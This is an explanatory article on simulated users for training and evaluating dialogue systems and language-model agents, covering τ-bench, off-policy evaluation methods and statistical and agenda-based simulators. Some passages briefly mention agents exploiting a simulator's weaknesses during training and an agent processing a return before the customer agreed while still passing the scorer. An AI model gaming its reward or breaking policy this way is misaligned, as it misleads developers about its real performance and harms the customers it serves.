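# Simulated users for training and testing interactive AI systems

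## What a simulated user is and what it is for

A simulated user, also called a user simulator, is a program that plays the human side of an interaction with a computer system. Developers use one to train or test systems whose work depends on what a person says or does next, such as telephone booking lines, search engines, recommender systems and language-model agents that handle a customer's request. Balog and Zhai (2024), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, define user simulation as the computational problem of producing a user's next action from the task, the system, some information about the user, and the history of the interaction.

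*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a set of tests for customer-service agents in which a language model plays the customer. One of the airline tasks is to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The details that follow are invented. Before the conversation starts, the customer model receives a written instruction to fly on 14 June, leave after ten in the morning, take the cheapest economy seat that fits, check one bag and decline insurance. Its first message asks only for a flight to Seattle. The agent, a second language model, asks for the departure city and the date, searches the airline's database and offers the cheapest seat it finds, on a flight at seven in the morning. The customer says this is too early. The agent offers a more expensive flight at noon, asks about bags and insurance, and reads the details back. After the customer confirms them, the agent writes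 the booking into the database. The customer then ends the conversation by sending a stop signal.

The customer model has the instruction and the conversation, but not the agent's searches or their results. The agent has the conversation, the search results and the airline's policy document, but not the instruction, so it gets the rule about mornings only because the customer model states it in response to the seven o'clock offer. If the agent had booked that flight without asking, nothing in its input would have shown the mistake. Only the scoring program has a record of how the database should look at the end. Scoring against this record requires each instruction to lead to exactly one correct outcome, so Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity. In the retail half of the benchmark, they ran each task more than 40 times.

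### The loop, and the user as part of the environment

Most simulated conversations follow the same pattern. The simulator starts with a user goal that the agent cannot see and writes the first user turn. The agent then sends a message or calls a tool. The simulator answers each message with another user turn, and the conversation continues until the simulator ends it or it reaches a turn limit. A reward, usually a single number, then records how well the agent did.

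These terms come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues (2006) describe them for the telephone systems of their day in *A Survey of Statistical User Simulation Techniques*. The *state* is the current situation. A simple flight-booking system might record whether the origin, destination, date and time are each unknown, known or confirmed. An *action* is something the system can do, such as asking for the date or checking the destination. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the whole conversation. Because users do not always answer in the same way, a learning algorithm tries to maximize the *expected* return, which is the average over many conversations.

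A designer can shape a system's behaviour through the reward without spelling out how to behave. Suppose a completed booking earns 20 points and each system action loses 1. A booking that takes six actions scores 14 and one that takes ten scores 10, so the reward favours shorter dialogues without specifying which questions to drop. The choice of reward depends on the product. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) describes a scheme in which extra turns count against a task-oriented system but in favour of a social chatbot, where designers take a long conversation as a sign of engagement.

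The agent also has to act without access to the full state, which is called *partial observability*. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) describes τ-bench this way and divides the hidden state into the contents of the database and the user's state, which includes identity, preferences revealed so far and progress through the dialogue. Database calls are deterministic, so the same call on the same database always has the same result. But the same message to the customer can get different replies, because the simulator samples each reply from a range of possible ones.

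In reinforcement learning, the rule that determines what follows an action is the environment's *transition function*. In a conversation, what follows the agent's message is whatever the user says next. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, therefore describe the user, human or simulated, as the environment's transition function. One formula puts the pieces together:

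$$J(\pi, U) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{n} \gamma^{k} r_{k}\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad u_{t+1} \sim U(\cdot \mid z, o_t, a_t)$$

Here *J* is the expected return, *π* the agent's policy and *U* the user. At turn *t* the agent has received *o*, everything visible to it so far, and chooses an action *a*. The user, who also has the hidden goal *z*, replies with *u*. Each *r* is the reward after one action, and the discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, can make late rewards count for less than early ones. τ-bench gives a single reward of 1 or 0 at the end, so without discounting *J* is the agent's success rate.

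Because the formula includes *U*, replacing one simulator with another changes the environment, even if the tasks, tools and scoring rule stay the same. Suh and colleagues point out that a language model prompted to act as a user tends to give predictable replies, which makes the transition function close to deterministic, whereas people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An agent trained only on predictable replies encounters a small part of what it will face in use.

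### Two jobs and two purposes

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish two jobs a simulator can do, producing the user's turns and judging the agent. The simulated customer in τ-bench only produces turns. A short program judges the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one and searching the agent's messages for required facts, such as the amount of a refund. This check is fast and hard to dispute, but Yao and colleagues, who created τ-bench, acknowledge that it can pass an agent that broke the rules, for instance by processing a return before the customer had agreed to it.

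Many conversations leave no database to check. For open-ended requests such as help with writing, Suh and colleagues had two other language models each score the whole conversation from 0 to 10. These judge models had access to the user's underlying intent, which the assistant did not, so they could assess whether the assistant had worked it out. The simulator itself can also rate the conversation. Zhou, Sun and colleagues surveyed human participants after each conversation about things like efficiency and willingness to use the agent again, and compared their answers with ratings from language models.

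Skill at one job does not guarantee skill at the other. Of the sixteen models in the main results of Zhou, Sun and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku came closest to the human survey ratings but was furthest from people in its style of conversation. The jobs also overlap in practice, because a simulated user that decides when to stop is already making a kind of judgement. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) work with long sessions in which people and agents build things like web apps. They warn that a simulated user can sound natural while approving a broken product. The agent then gets no chance to repair its work, regardless of who scores it afterwards.

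Simulated users are used to test and train interactive agents. In a test, the agent's policy stays fixed and the reward measures its performance. In training, an algorithm repeatedly uses the reward to change the policy. Schatzmann and colleagues describe the standard arrangement of the 2000s, in which researchers first fitted a user model to recorded dialogues between people and machines, then let the dialogue system learn by talking to that model. An error in the simulator makes a test result wrong but leaves the tested agent unchanged, whereas in training the error becomes part of what the agent learns.

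### Why developers do not simply use people

The obvious reason to simulate users is cost. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 participants to run the 165 tasks of τ-bench three times each with a single agent, and a second agent would have needed another round. Large companies can pay for such studies, but Balog and Zhai observe that smaller ones typically cannot, and that university researchers have rarely run studies of reasonable size on anyone but students.

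Paying for more human testers does not make a test repeatable, however. A person who has booked the Seattle flight once knows what the agent will ask the second time, and eventually tires of the task, so each new version of a system needs new people. A simulator can restart from the same instruction as many times as the developer likes. Yao and colleagues used this to measure consistency. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models they tested in 2024, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight of eight attempts was only about 25%.

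Learning needs far more conversations than testing does. Schatzmann and colleagues put the typical annotated collection of the time at around a thousand dialogues. They counted more than 100,000 combinations of state and action in even trivial problems, and one research group was working with a state space on the order of 10<sup>87</sup>. A learner doesn't need to visit every state, and most would never come up, but a thousand dialogues are too few in either case. A simulator can generate as many dialogues as the computing budget allows, including ones that follow strategies no existing system has tried.

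Simulated users also spare real people from dealing with an untrained system. In a common training scheme described in the same survey, the learner picks a random action with a probability that starts at 1 and falls to 0.1 during training. If such a system trained on real callers, the first ones would be asked questions chosen at random. On a booking line, this would waste their time and, as Balog and Zhai note, could leave them with a lasting bad impression of the company. Suh and colleagues say that one advantage of simulation is avoiding the safety risks of exposing people to undertrained models.

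### From word counts to language models

The statistical approach to simulated users began in 1997, when Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed predicting the user's next move from the system's last one, using probabilities that could be estimated from recorded dialogues. They modelled the meaning of each turn but not its wording, as did most later groups. Their simulated user had no lasting goal, so it could contradict itself. In an example from Schatzmann and colleagues, a caller is flying from New York and, one question later, to New York. Researchers gradually fixed this over the next eight years. Scheffler and Young gave the user a goal that stayed fixed throughout the dialogue, Pietquin added a simple memory of what the user had already said, and Georgila, Henderson and Lemon predicted the next move from a much longer record of the conversation. Later designs kept an agenda of what the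 user still had to say. All of these are *statistical simulators*, which draw the user's next move from probabilities set by hand or estimated from data.

Language models removed the need to define the possible moves in advance. A *role-playing simulator* is a general-purpose model told to act as a user. For example, Yao and colleagues used a 2023 version of GPT-4 to play the customer in τ-bench. This approach needs no recordings of real users, and Suh and colleagues call it the most common one. A *fine-tuned simulator* is a language model trained further on what real users wrote. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) presents such models as a basic simulation environment for conversations between users and AI systems.

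Researchers now use language-model users for training as well as testing. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes training environments in which simulated users ask for help with travel plans, resist persuasion or make vague requests. It also describes how these users have changed from cooperative customers with a task to users with moods and personalities. Rewards have become more complex too, going from a single score for success to scores from separate models for how the agent handled each aspect of the user.

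### When success with a simulator implies success with people

Higher scores with simulated users may not mean that an assistant has become better with real ones. Suh and colleagues trained several copies of the same assistant with the same judges and scoring rules, varying only the simulator. One copy, trained against a role-playing simulator, earned higher rewards from the judge models in conversations with that simulator than it had before training. But in a study with 283 participants, it won 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is statistically no better than chance. A copy trained against a fine-tuned simulator won 58%. Simulated users can also inflate test results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative and raised agents' success rates above what they achieved with people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) calls simulated users unreliable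 proxies in its subtitle.

In the notation above, a developer can compute *J* for a simulator but wants to know *J* for human users. How closely the two must agree depends on the claim. Anyone who reports that an agent completes 70% of bookings needs the two values to be close. Someone choosing between two agents only needs the simulator to rank them in the same order as human users would. Suppose a simulator added ten points to every agent's score. The scores would be wrong, but the choice would still be sound. If it added ten points to one agent and two to the other, the choice could be wrong as well. A developer who claims that training improved an agent needs the improvement to hold with human users too. There is an extra reason to doubt that it will, because the training algorithm has been searching for whatever works on that particular simulator.

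## Choosing between logged interactions and a simulated user

If a company already runs a booking agent, its recorded conversations with real customers are better evidence about that agent than any simulation. They show how often customers got a booking, where they gave up and what they asked for that the agent could not do. Balog and Zhai describe the behaviour of real users on a running system as the most direct measure of its quality, but point out that it cannot cover a system that nobody has used yet.

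Suppose the current agent always starts by offering the cheapest flight to Seattle, and a new version asks what time the customer wants to leave. In the log, the customer's next message responds to the flight offer. The log doesn't show how the same customer would have answered the new question, and the rest of the conversation depends on that answer. Estimating a new policy's performance from an old policy's conversations is called *off-policy evaluation*.

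### Replaying a conversation up to one turn

One way to test a new agent on logged conversations, without knowing how the user would have answered it, is to score one reply at a time. The tester cuts a recorded conversation just before one of the agent's turns, gives the new agent everything up to that point and scores its reply. For the next turn, the tester discards that reply and goes back to the recorded text. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) calls such tests static, as opposed to interactive tasks, in which the agent's choices affect what it observes later.

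*Fixed-prefix replay* gives a new agent the start of a logged conversation and tests its next reply. It takes little compute, is repeatable, and works for mistakes that are visible in one reply, such as a wrong database call or a misquoted price. But the new agent faces only situations that the old one created. If the old agent always had the travel date by its third turn, replay from later turns cannot reveal that the new agent forgets to ask for it. Replay can also inflate scores on later turns, because correct earlier actions in the recorded context give the agent a pattern to copy, according to *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for agents that call tools.

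Scoring the reply by its resemblance to the recorded one adds another source of error. Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, had people rate 24 flight-booking agents and found an average correlation of −0.04 between those ratings and BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference reply.

Recommender researchers have a similar habit of testing models by next-item prediction, in which a model receives a user's past clicks and has to rank the item the user clicked next near the top of its list. Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning-based Recommendation*, found that 22 of 24 papers with offline evaluations of recommenders based on reinforcement learning used this test. They object that it gives no credit for a recommendation whose benefit comes later, even though later benefits are the reason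 for using reinforcement learning. It also treats the recorded click as the right answer, although the user could only click on what the old system showed, so the test favours imitation of that system. Finally, a model can rank the recorded item high but, in use, recommend an untested item that it ranked even higher because it badly overestimated that item's value.

### Weighting whole conversations

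*Inverse propensity weighting* keeps each conversation whole, with its real outcome, and changes how much it counts. A propensity is the probability with which the old policy chose an action. If the new policy would have taken the recorded actions twice as often as the old one did, the conversation counts double. For *N* logged conversations with returns *R*, the estimate is

$$\hat{J}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}{\pi_0(a_{i,t} \mid o_{i,t})}$$

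where *π*<sub>0</sub> is the old policy, *π* the new one and *T* the number of agent turns. The probability of a whole conversation also includes the probabilities of the user's replies, but these are the same under both policies and cancel in the ratio. This is the attraction of the method: it needs no model of the user at all.

Reweighting logged conversations requires three things. The old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take, a condition called *overlap*, because reweighting can't make up for conversations that are missing from the log. The developer must know the old policy's action probabilities or be able to estimate them well from the log. The new agent's users must also resemble the logged users in both their goals and how they reply.

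Even when all three hold, the weights can make the estimate unreliable. In an invented example, the agent chooses between actions A and B at every turn. The old policy picks A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the new one uses 0.3 and 0.7. Each A in the log multiplies the weight by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each B multiplies it by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. After five turns of B, the weight is 3.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 525.

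Only about three of the 10,000 logged dialogues consist of five Bs, but the estimate has to use them to represent the 17% of conversations that would go this way under the new policy. If one of those three customers hung up for an unrelated reason, such as the doorbell ringing, the estimate would drop by about five percentage points.

A standard measure of how much information is lost through weighting is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. Since the weights average 1, this is roughly the number of dialogues divided by the mean squared weight. For one turn the mean squared weight is 0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5² = 2.5625, and for five turns it is 2.5625<sup>5</sup>, or about 110. The 10,000 dialogues therefore provide about as much information as 90 conversations with the new policy. If the dialogues had one turn each, the effective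 sample size would be about 3,900, and if they had ten, it would be less than one.

Developers can reduce the effect of very large weights by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*, or by clipping every weight above some limit, but both methods can bias the estimate. In the example, a limit of 50 on the whole-dialogue weights would steady the estimate but cut the share of the five-B conversations from 17% to about 2%, so the estimate would largely leave out a common outcome of the new policy.

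### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to reduce the variance is to predict the outcome with a model and use the weights only to correct the model's errors. For a single decision, the *doubly robust* estimate is

$$\hat{J}_{\mathrm{DR}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\hat{q}(o_i, \pi) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat{q}(o_i, a_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the return the model predicts if the new policy chooses the action. The second is the model's error on the logged action, weighted as before.

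Suppose, in the invented example, that the model predicts success in 50% of cases after A and 60% after B, while the true rate is 50% for both. The model alone puts the new policy's success rate at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 57%. In the log, B makes up 20% of the actions, has a weight of 3.5 and falls short of the prediction by 10 points on average. The correction is therefore 0.2 × 3.5 × −10 = −7 points, which brings the estimate to the true 50%. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the model's errors would have averaged zero, so the correction would not have changed the estimate on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased if either the model or the weights are correct, which is where the name comes from.

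When the model is good, the weights multiply only small errors. But the weights are a product over turns, so they still grow over a conversation of several turns, and if the model is also poor, the estimate is unreliable.

### When every reply is an action

A language model's action is an entire reply rather than a choice between A and B, and two models seldom give the same reply a similar probability. In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that the weights between agents spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude on four benchmarks, including simulated web shopping and household tasks.

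Weighting can also fail on single replies. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested it on single replies to 4,961 prompts, with GPT-5 rather than people as the reference judge. Their stabilized weights had an effective sample size above 80%, but estimates based on them ranked pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance. The logging model had rarely written the kind of reply that the new model typically would, and stabilizing the weights could not make up for the missing replies. The recomputed probabilities were also unreliable. For a copy of the logging model, every weight should be 1, but the effective sample size was only 26%.

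Generating new replies and scoring them with a judge model calibrated on a small set of reference scores worked, getting 94.4% of pairs right on average. Doubly robust estimation, which added the logged replies, got 94.1%. These tests used single replies, so no user had to respond to the new text. In a conversation, generating replies beyond the first turn requires a user, so this method would again need a simulated one.

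Weighting becomes more practical if the developer redefines the action as a choice among a few options. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) kept the language model behind a health coach fixed and compared only policies for choosing which tool to call (or none) and whether to answer briefly or in detail, which gave eight possible actions per turn. They estimated the old policy's action probabilities from the log and clipped weights at 50. They also treated each turn as a separate decision, so they do not claim to have measured the effect on whole conversations. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes treating each turn separately as typical in evaluating recommenders.

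In the study's log, a policy of always using a tool had the highest average reward overall, but for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence it did worse than never using one. The study had seven participants in four groups, so at least one group had no more than one member. The result is better evidence that the method can run on real logs than that the coach should treat these groups differently.

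For their booking agents, Jiang and colleagues used their method, ENIGMA, which trains a language model to estimate directly how much more often the new agent would reach each logged situation and reply than the logging agents did. ENIGMA uses this ratio as the weight instead of multiplying propensities. The true ratio can still be as extreme as a product of propensities, because a situation includes the whole conversation so far. The gain comes from the pretrained language model, which can treat differently worded conversations as similar.

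Twenty people talked to each of the 24 agents five times. ENIGMA then estimated each agent's score from the other 23 agents' conversations, and its estimates correlated with the human scores at 0.96 on average. A simulated customer trained on human dialogues and the agents' logs reached 0.73. Among the better agents, where a developer would most need help choosing, ENIGMA's correlation was 0.89 and the simulated customer's was 0.37.

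This is the strongest result for logs over simulators in dialogue, but the agents were similar, trained on different portions of one dataset with different settings. In a second experiment with chit-chat systems, the correlation fell from 0.97 to 0.65 when Jiang and colleagues removed the logs of agents similar to the one under test. They also explain that recordings of human booking clerks could not replace agent logs because the clerks almost always booked the right ticket, so their dialogues contain few of the failures that the agents produce.

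### What a simulator fitted to logs changes

Instead of weighting old conversations, a developer can fit a simulated user to them and have the new policy converse with it. This avoids the variance caused by very large weights, and the developer can run simulated conversations until chance hardly affects the average. But differences between the simulator and real users introduce *bias*, an error that more simulated conversations do not reduce.

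A biased simulator can still be more accurate than a weighted estimate from logged dialogues. In the example with A and B, if the new policy succeeds about half the time, an effective sample of 90 gives the weighted estimate a standard error of about five percentage points. A simulator that is consistently three points too high would usually be closer to the truth. With roughly 30,000 logged dialogues instead of 10,000, the two would be about equally accurate, and with more than that, the weighted estimate would be better. However, the developer can't calculate the simulator's bias from the log, as they can the standard error.

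The bias tends to be largest where the new policy differs most from the old one, since the simulator has few real replies to learn from there. The five-B conversations are as rare in its training data as they were in the weighted average. Errors also accumulate, because an unrealistic reply at turn two changes what the agent does at turn three, and the simulator must then respond to a situation even further from its data. Logs also reflect what the old system showed people, and a simulator can reproduce this bias. Huang, Oosterhuis and colleagues (2020) therefore worked on removing such biases from recommender simulators.

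Liu and colleagues' learned model of the environment ranked policies with an average rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 is the correct order, compared with 0.48 for the best weighting method and −0.15 for doubly robust estimation. However, most of the tests compared only five policies, which differed in how often a random action replaced the agent's own, and on one test the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1. The shop and household environments were also programs with regular responses and contained no human users, whereas Jiang and colleagues' simulator had to imitate people. This difference may explain why a learned model did best in Liu and colleagues' study but not in Jiang and colleagues'.

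Developers can also train on logs without a simulator. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) fits a model that predicts the final return from a conversation so far and a candidate reply, then trains the agent to write replies that this model scores highly. The improved agent then collects new conversations and the process repeats, so the logs stay up to date with the policy. Training on a single fixed log can lead the agent to write replies that the data do not cover. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025), which uses a fixed log, describes the log's quality as critical and measures its gains with judge models rather than people. Testing on the same log does not guard against this problem. Deffayet and colleagues warn that a policy trained and evaluated with the same propensity weights looks optimal regardless of its actual performance.

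### The log-similarity check of 2005

An older method uses logs to check a policy trained in simulation. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) used 643 recorded dialogues between real callers and four hand-written systems to check three flight-booking policies, each trained against a different statistical simulator. They tested whether the dialogues that happened to resemble a learned policy had gone better than the rest.

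Each system action in a dialogue received a score based on how the learned policy ranked it among all the actions available at that point. The top-ranked action scored 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and the dialogue's similarity to the policy was the average of these scores. The reward was 25 points for each of four travel details the system obtained and another 25 for each one it confirmed, minus one point per action. The correlation between similarity and reward was 0.28 for the policy trained against Pietquin's simulator, which had a goal and a memory. It was 0.21 for a policy trained against an earlier simulator by Levin and colleagues, and 0.16 for one trained against the simple 1997 model of Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini. Under two other definitions of similarity, all the correlations were also positive, and the policy trained against Pietquin's simulator still had the highest.

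Schatzmann and colleagues call the 0.16 correlation statistically insignificant because it is below 0.195, but that is the threshold for a sample of about 100. For 643 independent dialogues, the threshold would be near 0.08. The correct threshold is probably somewhat higher than 0.08, because fewer than 100 callers made all the recordings and dialogues with the same caller are not independent.

Even if it is statistically significant, a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in reward. It also does not show that following the policy caused the better outcomes. A caller who speaks clearly lets any system move quickly through its questions, which could raise both the similarity and the reward. The correlation also gives no success rate for the learned policy, and Schatzmann and colleagues acknowledge that the method provides no absolute measure of quality.

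Schatzmann and colleagues recommend using the log to check that a policy is not merely exploiting its simulator's weaknesses, but their results cast doubt on this check. All three policies opened by asking for all four travel details at once. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to cope badly with this and blamed simulators that were too cooperative. The recorded systems asked for far fewer details at a time, so the log contained little evidence about the policies' most questionable behaviour, yet the correlations were still positive.

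### A rule for choosing

The choice depends first on *overlap*, or how often the old agent did what the new one would do. Logs provide useful evidence when the agents differ in only a few choices, such as when to call a tool, and the old agent made the new one's choices reasonably often. They provide little evidence about a new agent that writes different replies throughout. Landesberg and Narayan suggest relying on logged replies only if at least 70% of them are typical of what the new model would write. In their tests, only near-copies of the model that produced the logs met this standard. Developers can create overlap in advance by letting the running agent choose at random between a few acceptable options.

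The *horizon*, the number of turns over which the agents' choices differ, determines how quickly the weights grow. If the horizon is one or two turns, weighting or doubly robust estimation is a sensible first choice. If it is longer, the developer should calculate the effective sample size from the raw weights before looking at the estimate. A low effective sample size rules out weighting, but a high one does not prove that the log covers the new policy.

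Both methods also depend on recorded probabilities. If the agent logs the probability of each choice as it makes it, the developer does not have to reconstruct these probabilities later. Without recorded probabilities, estimates are defensible when the agent chooses among a few discrete actions, but doubtful when it produces free text. A method like ENIGMA works without them but needs logs from several similar agents.

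When any of these conditions fails, fixed-prefix replay can still catch bad single replies, but testing whole conversations without people requires a simulator. How far to trust the simulator depends on the human trials available. In the example, 10,000 logged dialogues gave as much information as about 90 conversations with the new policy, so a developer who can run 100 real conversations would learn slightly more from them than from the entire log. If there are too many candidates to test each with people, Liu and colleagues propose ranking them offline, then running a small number of live tests on the best ones and those that are hardest to tell apart. The same trials can also be used to correct the simulated scores. Without any human trials, a simulated result can help a developer decide what to test next, but it can't tell them what success rate to promise customers.

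## Building a simulator from goals, rules and statistics

The simplest statistical simulator is a table of how often real callers gave each reply to each kind of system turn. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini, who proposed it in 1997, would ideally have predicted a reply from the whole conversation so far. But a long conversation rarely occurs twice in the same set of recordings, which leaves almost nothing to count, so they kept only the system's last turn:

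$$P(u_{t+1} \mid a_t, u_t, a_{t-1}, u_{t-1}, \ldots) \approx P(u_{t+1} \mid a_t)$$

The system's action *a* and the user's reply *u* are both *dialogue acts*, which represent the meaning of a turn without its wording. A caller who says "somewhere central" and one who says "in the middle of town" both perform the act inform(area=central). The design is called the *bigram model* because each probability involves a pair of acts.

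### Giving the caller a goal and a memory

A bigram model produced the simulated caller who was flying from New York to New York. *Consistent Goal-Directed User Model for Realistic Man-Machine Task-Oriented Spoken Dialogue Simulation* (Pietquin, 2006) gives a similar example of a caller who says it is leaving from Brussels and later confirms a train journey from Paris to Paris. The model doesn't store the caller's earlier answers, so it can draw a new departure city whenever the topic comes up. If 50 cities are equally likely, a caller who hears the same question twice gives the same answer only one time in 50. Pietquin notes that the length of a conversation then depends on the number of possible answers to a question, which it shouldn't.

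Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini later removed the replies that make no sense. Dialogue researchers call each detail the system needs, such as the departure city, a *slot*. In the Levin model, when the system asks about one slot, the caller can provide that slot or a different one, and replies outside a short list have a probability of zero. Schatzmann and colleagues explain in their 2006 survey that these probabilities implicitly set how cooperative the caller is and how much initiative it takes. But each reply depends only on the last system turn, so the caller can still contradict itself, and nothing in the model makes it give up.

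Scheffler and Young stored the simulated caller's fixed goal as a table of slots and values, and drew every path a conversation could take as a network of choice points. In their cinema example, the caller randomly mumbles something incomprehensible some of the time. Otherwise, it asks for a list of films or for showtimes, depending on its goal. They estimated the probabilities of the random choices from data, but someone had to map out the paths for each new application, and they could automate only part of this work.

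Pietquin avoided the network by keeping Levin's short list of replies and making their probabilities depend on a goal and a memory:

$$P(\text{provide } s_i \mid \text{request } s_i,\ \text{goal},\ \text{memory})$$

Each slot in the goal has a value and a priority, and the memory is a counter for each slot. In Pietquin's example, the caller wants to reach Paris at one in the afternoon. Because the arrival time has a high priority, it refuses a later train. When the counter for the destination reaches three, the caller hangs up. (In the printed example it also confirms Brussels as its destination. This is probably a slip in the wording, since the underlying act names no city.)

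The counter limits the caller's patience, and the priorities determine what the caller will compromise on. But Pietquin set these probabilities by hand, so the example illustrates how an impatient caller might behave but isn't evidence of when real callers hang up.

### The agenda-based simulator

Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues (2007), in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, wanted to train a system before they had any recordings of people using it. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the formal model of partial observability.) They needed a simulator with few enough probabilities to set by hand, but with a caller that could pursue a goal over many turns. They divided the caller's state *S* into an agenda *A* and a goal *G*, and the goal into constraints *C* and requests *R*:

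$$S = (A, G), \qquad G = (C, R)$$

The constraints describe the venue the caller wants, such as a central bar that serves beer. The requests are the details the caller wants to find out, such as the phone number, and they start empty. The agenda is a stack of dialogue acts that the caller has yet to perform. The simulator uses the system's database to draw a random goal, then turns each constraint into an inform act and each request into a request act. It places these acts on the stack, with bye() at the bottom.

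To speak, the caller takes the top *n* acts off the stack, an operation called *popping*, and combines them into one turn. If the stack holds *N* acts, with number *N* on top, the probability of a turn *u* is

$$P(u \mid S) = \delta(u,\ A[N-n+1 \,..\, N])$$

where *δ* is 1 if *u* consists of exactly these acts and 0 otherwise. Once the simulator has drawn *n*, nothing else about the turn is left to chance. A high *n* produces a caller who volunteers a lot at once. Schatzmann and colleagues recommend any distribution that mostly yields small numbers.

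After the system replies with *a*, the simulator updates the goal and then the agenda. Writing *S'* for the state after the caller has spoken and *S''* for the state after the system's reply, this gives

$$P(S'' \mid a, S') = P(G'' \mid a, G')\; P(A'' \mid a, A', G'')$$

Each request in the goal either stays as it was or is filled in with the information the system has just given, depending partly on whether that information fits the constraints. The simulated user can keep its constraints, add one or change the value of one, for instance from beer to "don't care". The probabilities of these changes depend on a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the system has just said that no venue matches.

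For each item in the system's turn, the simulator places, or *pushes*, one act on top of the agenda's stack. If the system gets a detail wrong, the new act might negate it or give the correct value. Each push depends only on one item and the goal, so the designer can set its probabilities without considering every possible agenda. After the pushes, a fixed clean-up step removes duplicates and requests for information the caller already has.

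### A conversation about a bar

Schatzmann and colleagues illustrate the model with a caller who wants a central bar that serves beer and needs its name, address and phone number. The table shows the agenda before each of the caller's turns. The top of the stack is on the left, and the names of the acts are shortened.

| Caller's turn | Agenda | Acts popped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | inform bar, inform beer, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye | 2 |
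| 2 | negate, inform cheap, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye | 1 |
| 3 | affirm, inform cheap, inform central, ask name, ask address, ask phone, bye | 3 |
| 4 | ask phone, bye | 1 |
| 5 | bye | 1 |

The simulator first pops two acts from its stack and asks for a bar that serves beer. The system mistakes this for a request for a wine bar and asks about the price range. The simulator responds to both items by pushing two acts onto the stack, one to correct wine to beer and one to answer "cheap". The original goal did not mention price, so "cheap" is a new constraint.

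On its second turn, the caller pops only the correction and says it wants beer. The answer about the price stays on the stack, which Schatzmann and colleagues describe as a simple model of memory. The system asks the caller to confirm that it wants a bar serving beer, and the simulator pushes an affirmation onto the stack. The caller then pops three acts, so it says yes and asks for something cheap in the town centre.

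The system then recommends Murphy's on Main Square. This gives the caller a name and an address, so the clean-up step removes both requests, leaving only the request for the phone number and the goodbye. The caller asks for the number, gets it and says goodbye.

This caller is consistent because its acts come from a goal that changes only through explicit updates. It is also more patient than Pietquin's. The goodbye stays at the bottom of the stack, and the 2007 design describes no way for the caller to leave early, so it could correct a misunderstood beer order ten times. It is cooperative because a question from the system normally puts an answer on top of the stack, ahead of whatever the caller had planned to say.

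### Why the model is probabilistic

Balog and Zhai consider it incorrect to call the agenda-based simulator rule-based, though researchers often do. The model specifies probabilities for how many acts the caller pops, what the simulator pushes and how the goal changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the caller in the example pops one act with probability 0.6, two with 0.3 and three with 0.1. The caller would then open by asking for a bar in 60% of conversations, for a bar serving beer in 30%, and for a central bar serving beer in 10%.

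The label probably comes from how people use the model. Schatzmann and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves, as many later developers did, and some steps, such as the clean-up, do follow fixed rules. But a developer with recordings can estimate the probabilities from them instead.

A recording contains what callers said but not what was on their agendas. In *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda*, Schatzmann, Thomson and Young (2007) treated the agenda as a hidden variable and reduced the enormous number of possible agendas to a smaller set of summaries. In *Parameter estimation for agenda-based user simulation*, Keizer, Gašić and colleagues (2010) objected that this approach does not easily extend to callers who change their goal during a conversation.

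### Estimating the probabilities from real dialogues

Keizer and colleagues left most of the simulator as its designers had written it and estimated only the parameters that govern its random choices. They identified 23 *random decision points*, with 27 parameters in total. At one, a caller who has received a suitable offer either accepts it or changes its goal. At another, a caller stating one constraint decides whether to add another in the same turn.

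Keizer and colleagues used recordings from a trial of a tourist-information system with real users. Annotators had transcribed the calls and labelled what each caller said with dialogue acts. The researchers first inferred each caller's goal from the whole conversation. For example, a caller whose speech was labelled inform(area=central) at any point must have wanted somewhere central. They then gave the simulator this goal and the system's recorded turn, and ran it many times with every option equally likely at each decision. Whenever the simulator produced the same act as the real caller, they recorded the decisions that had led to that act.

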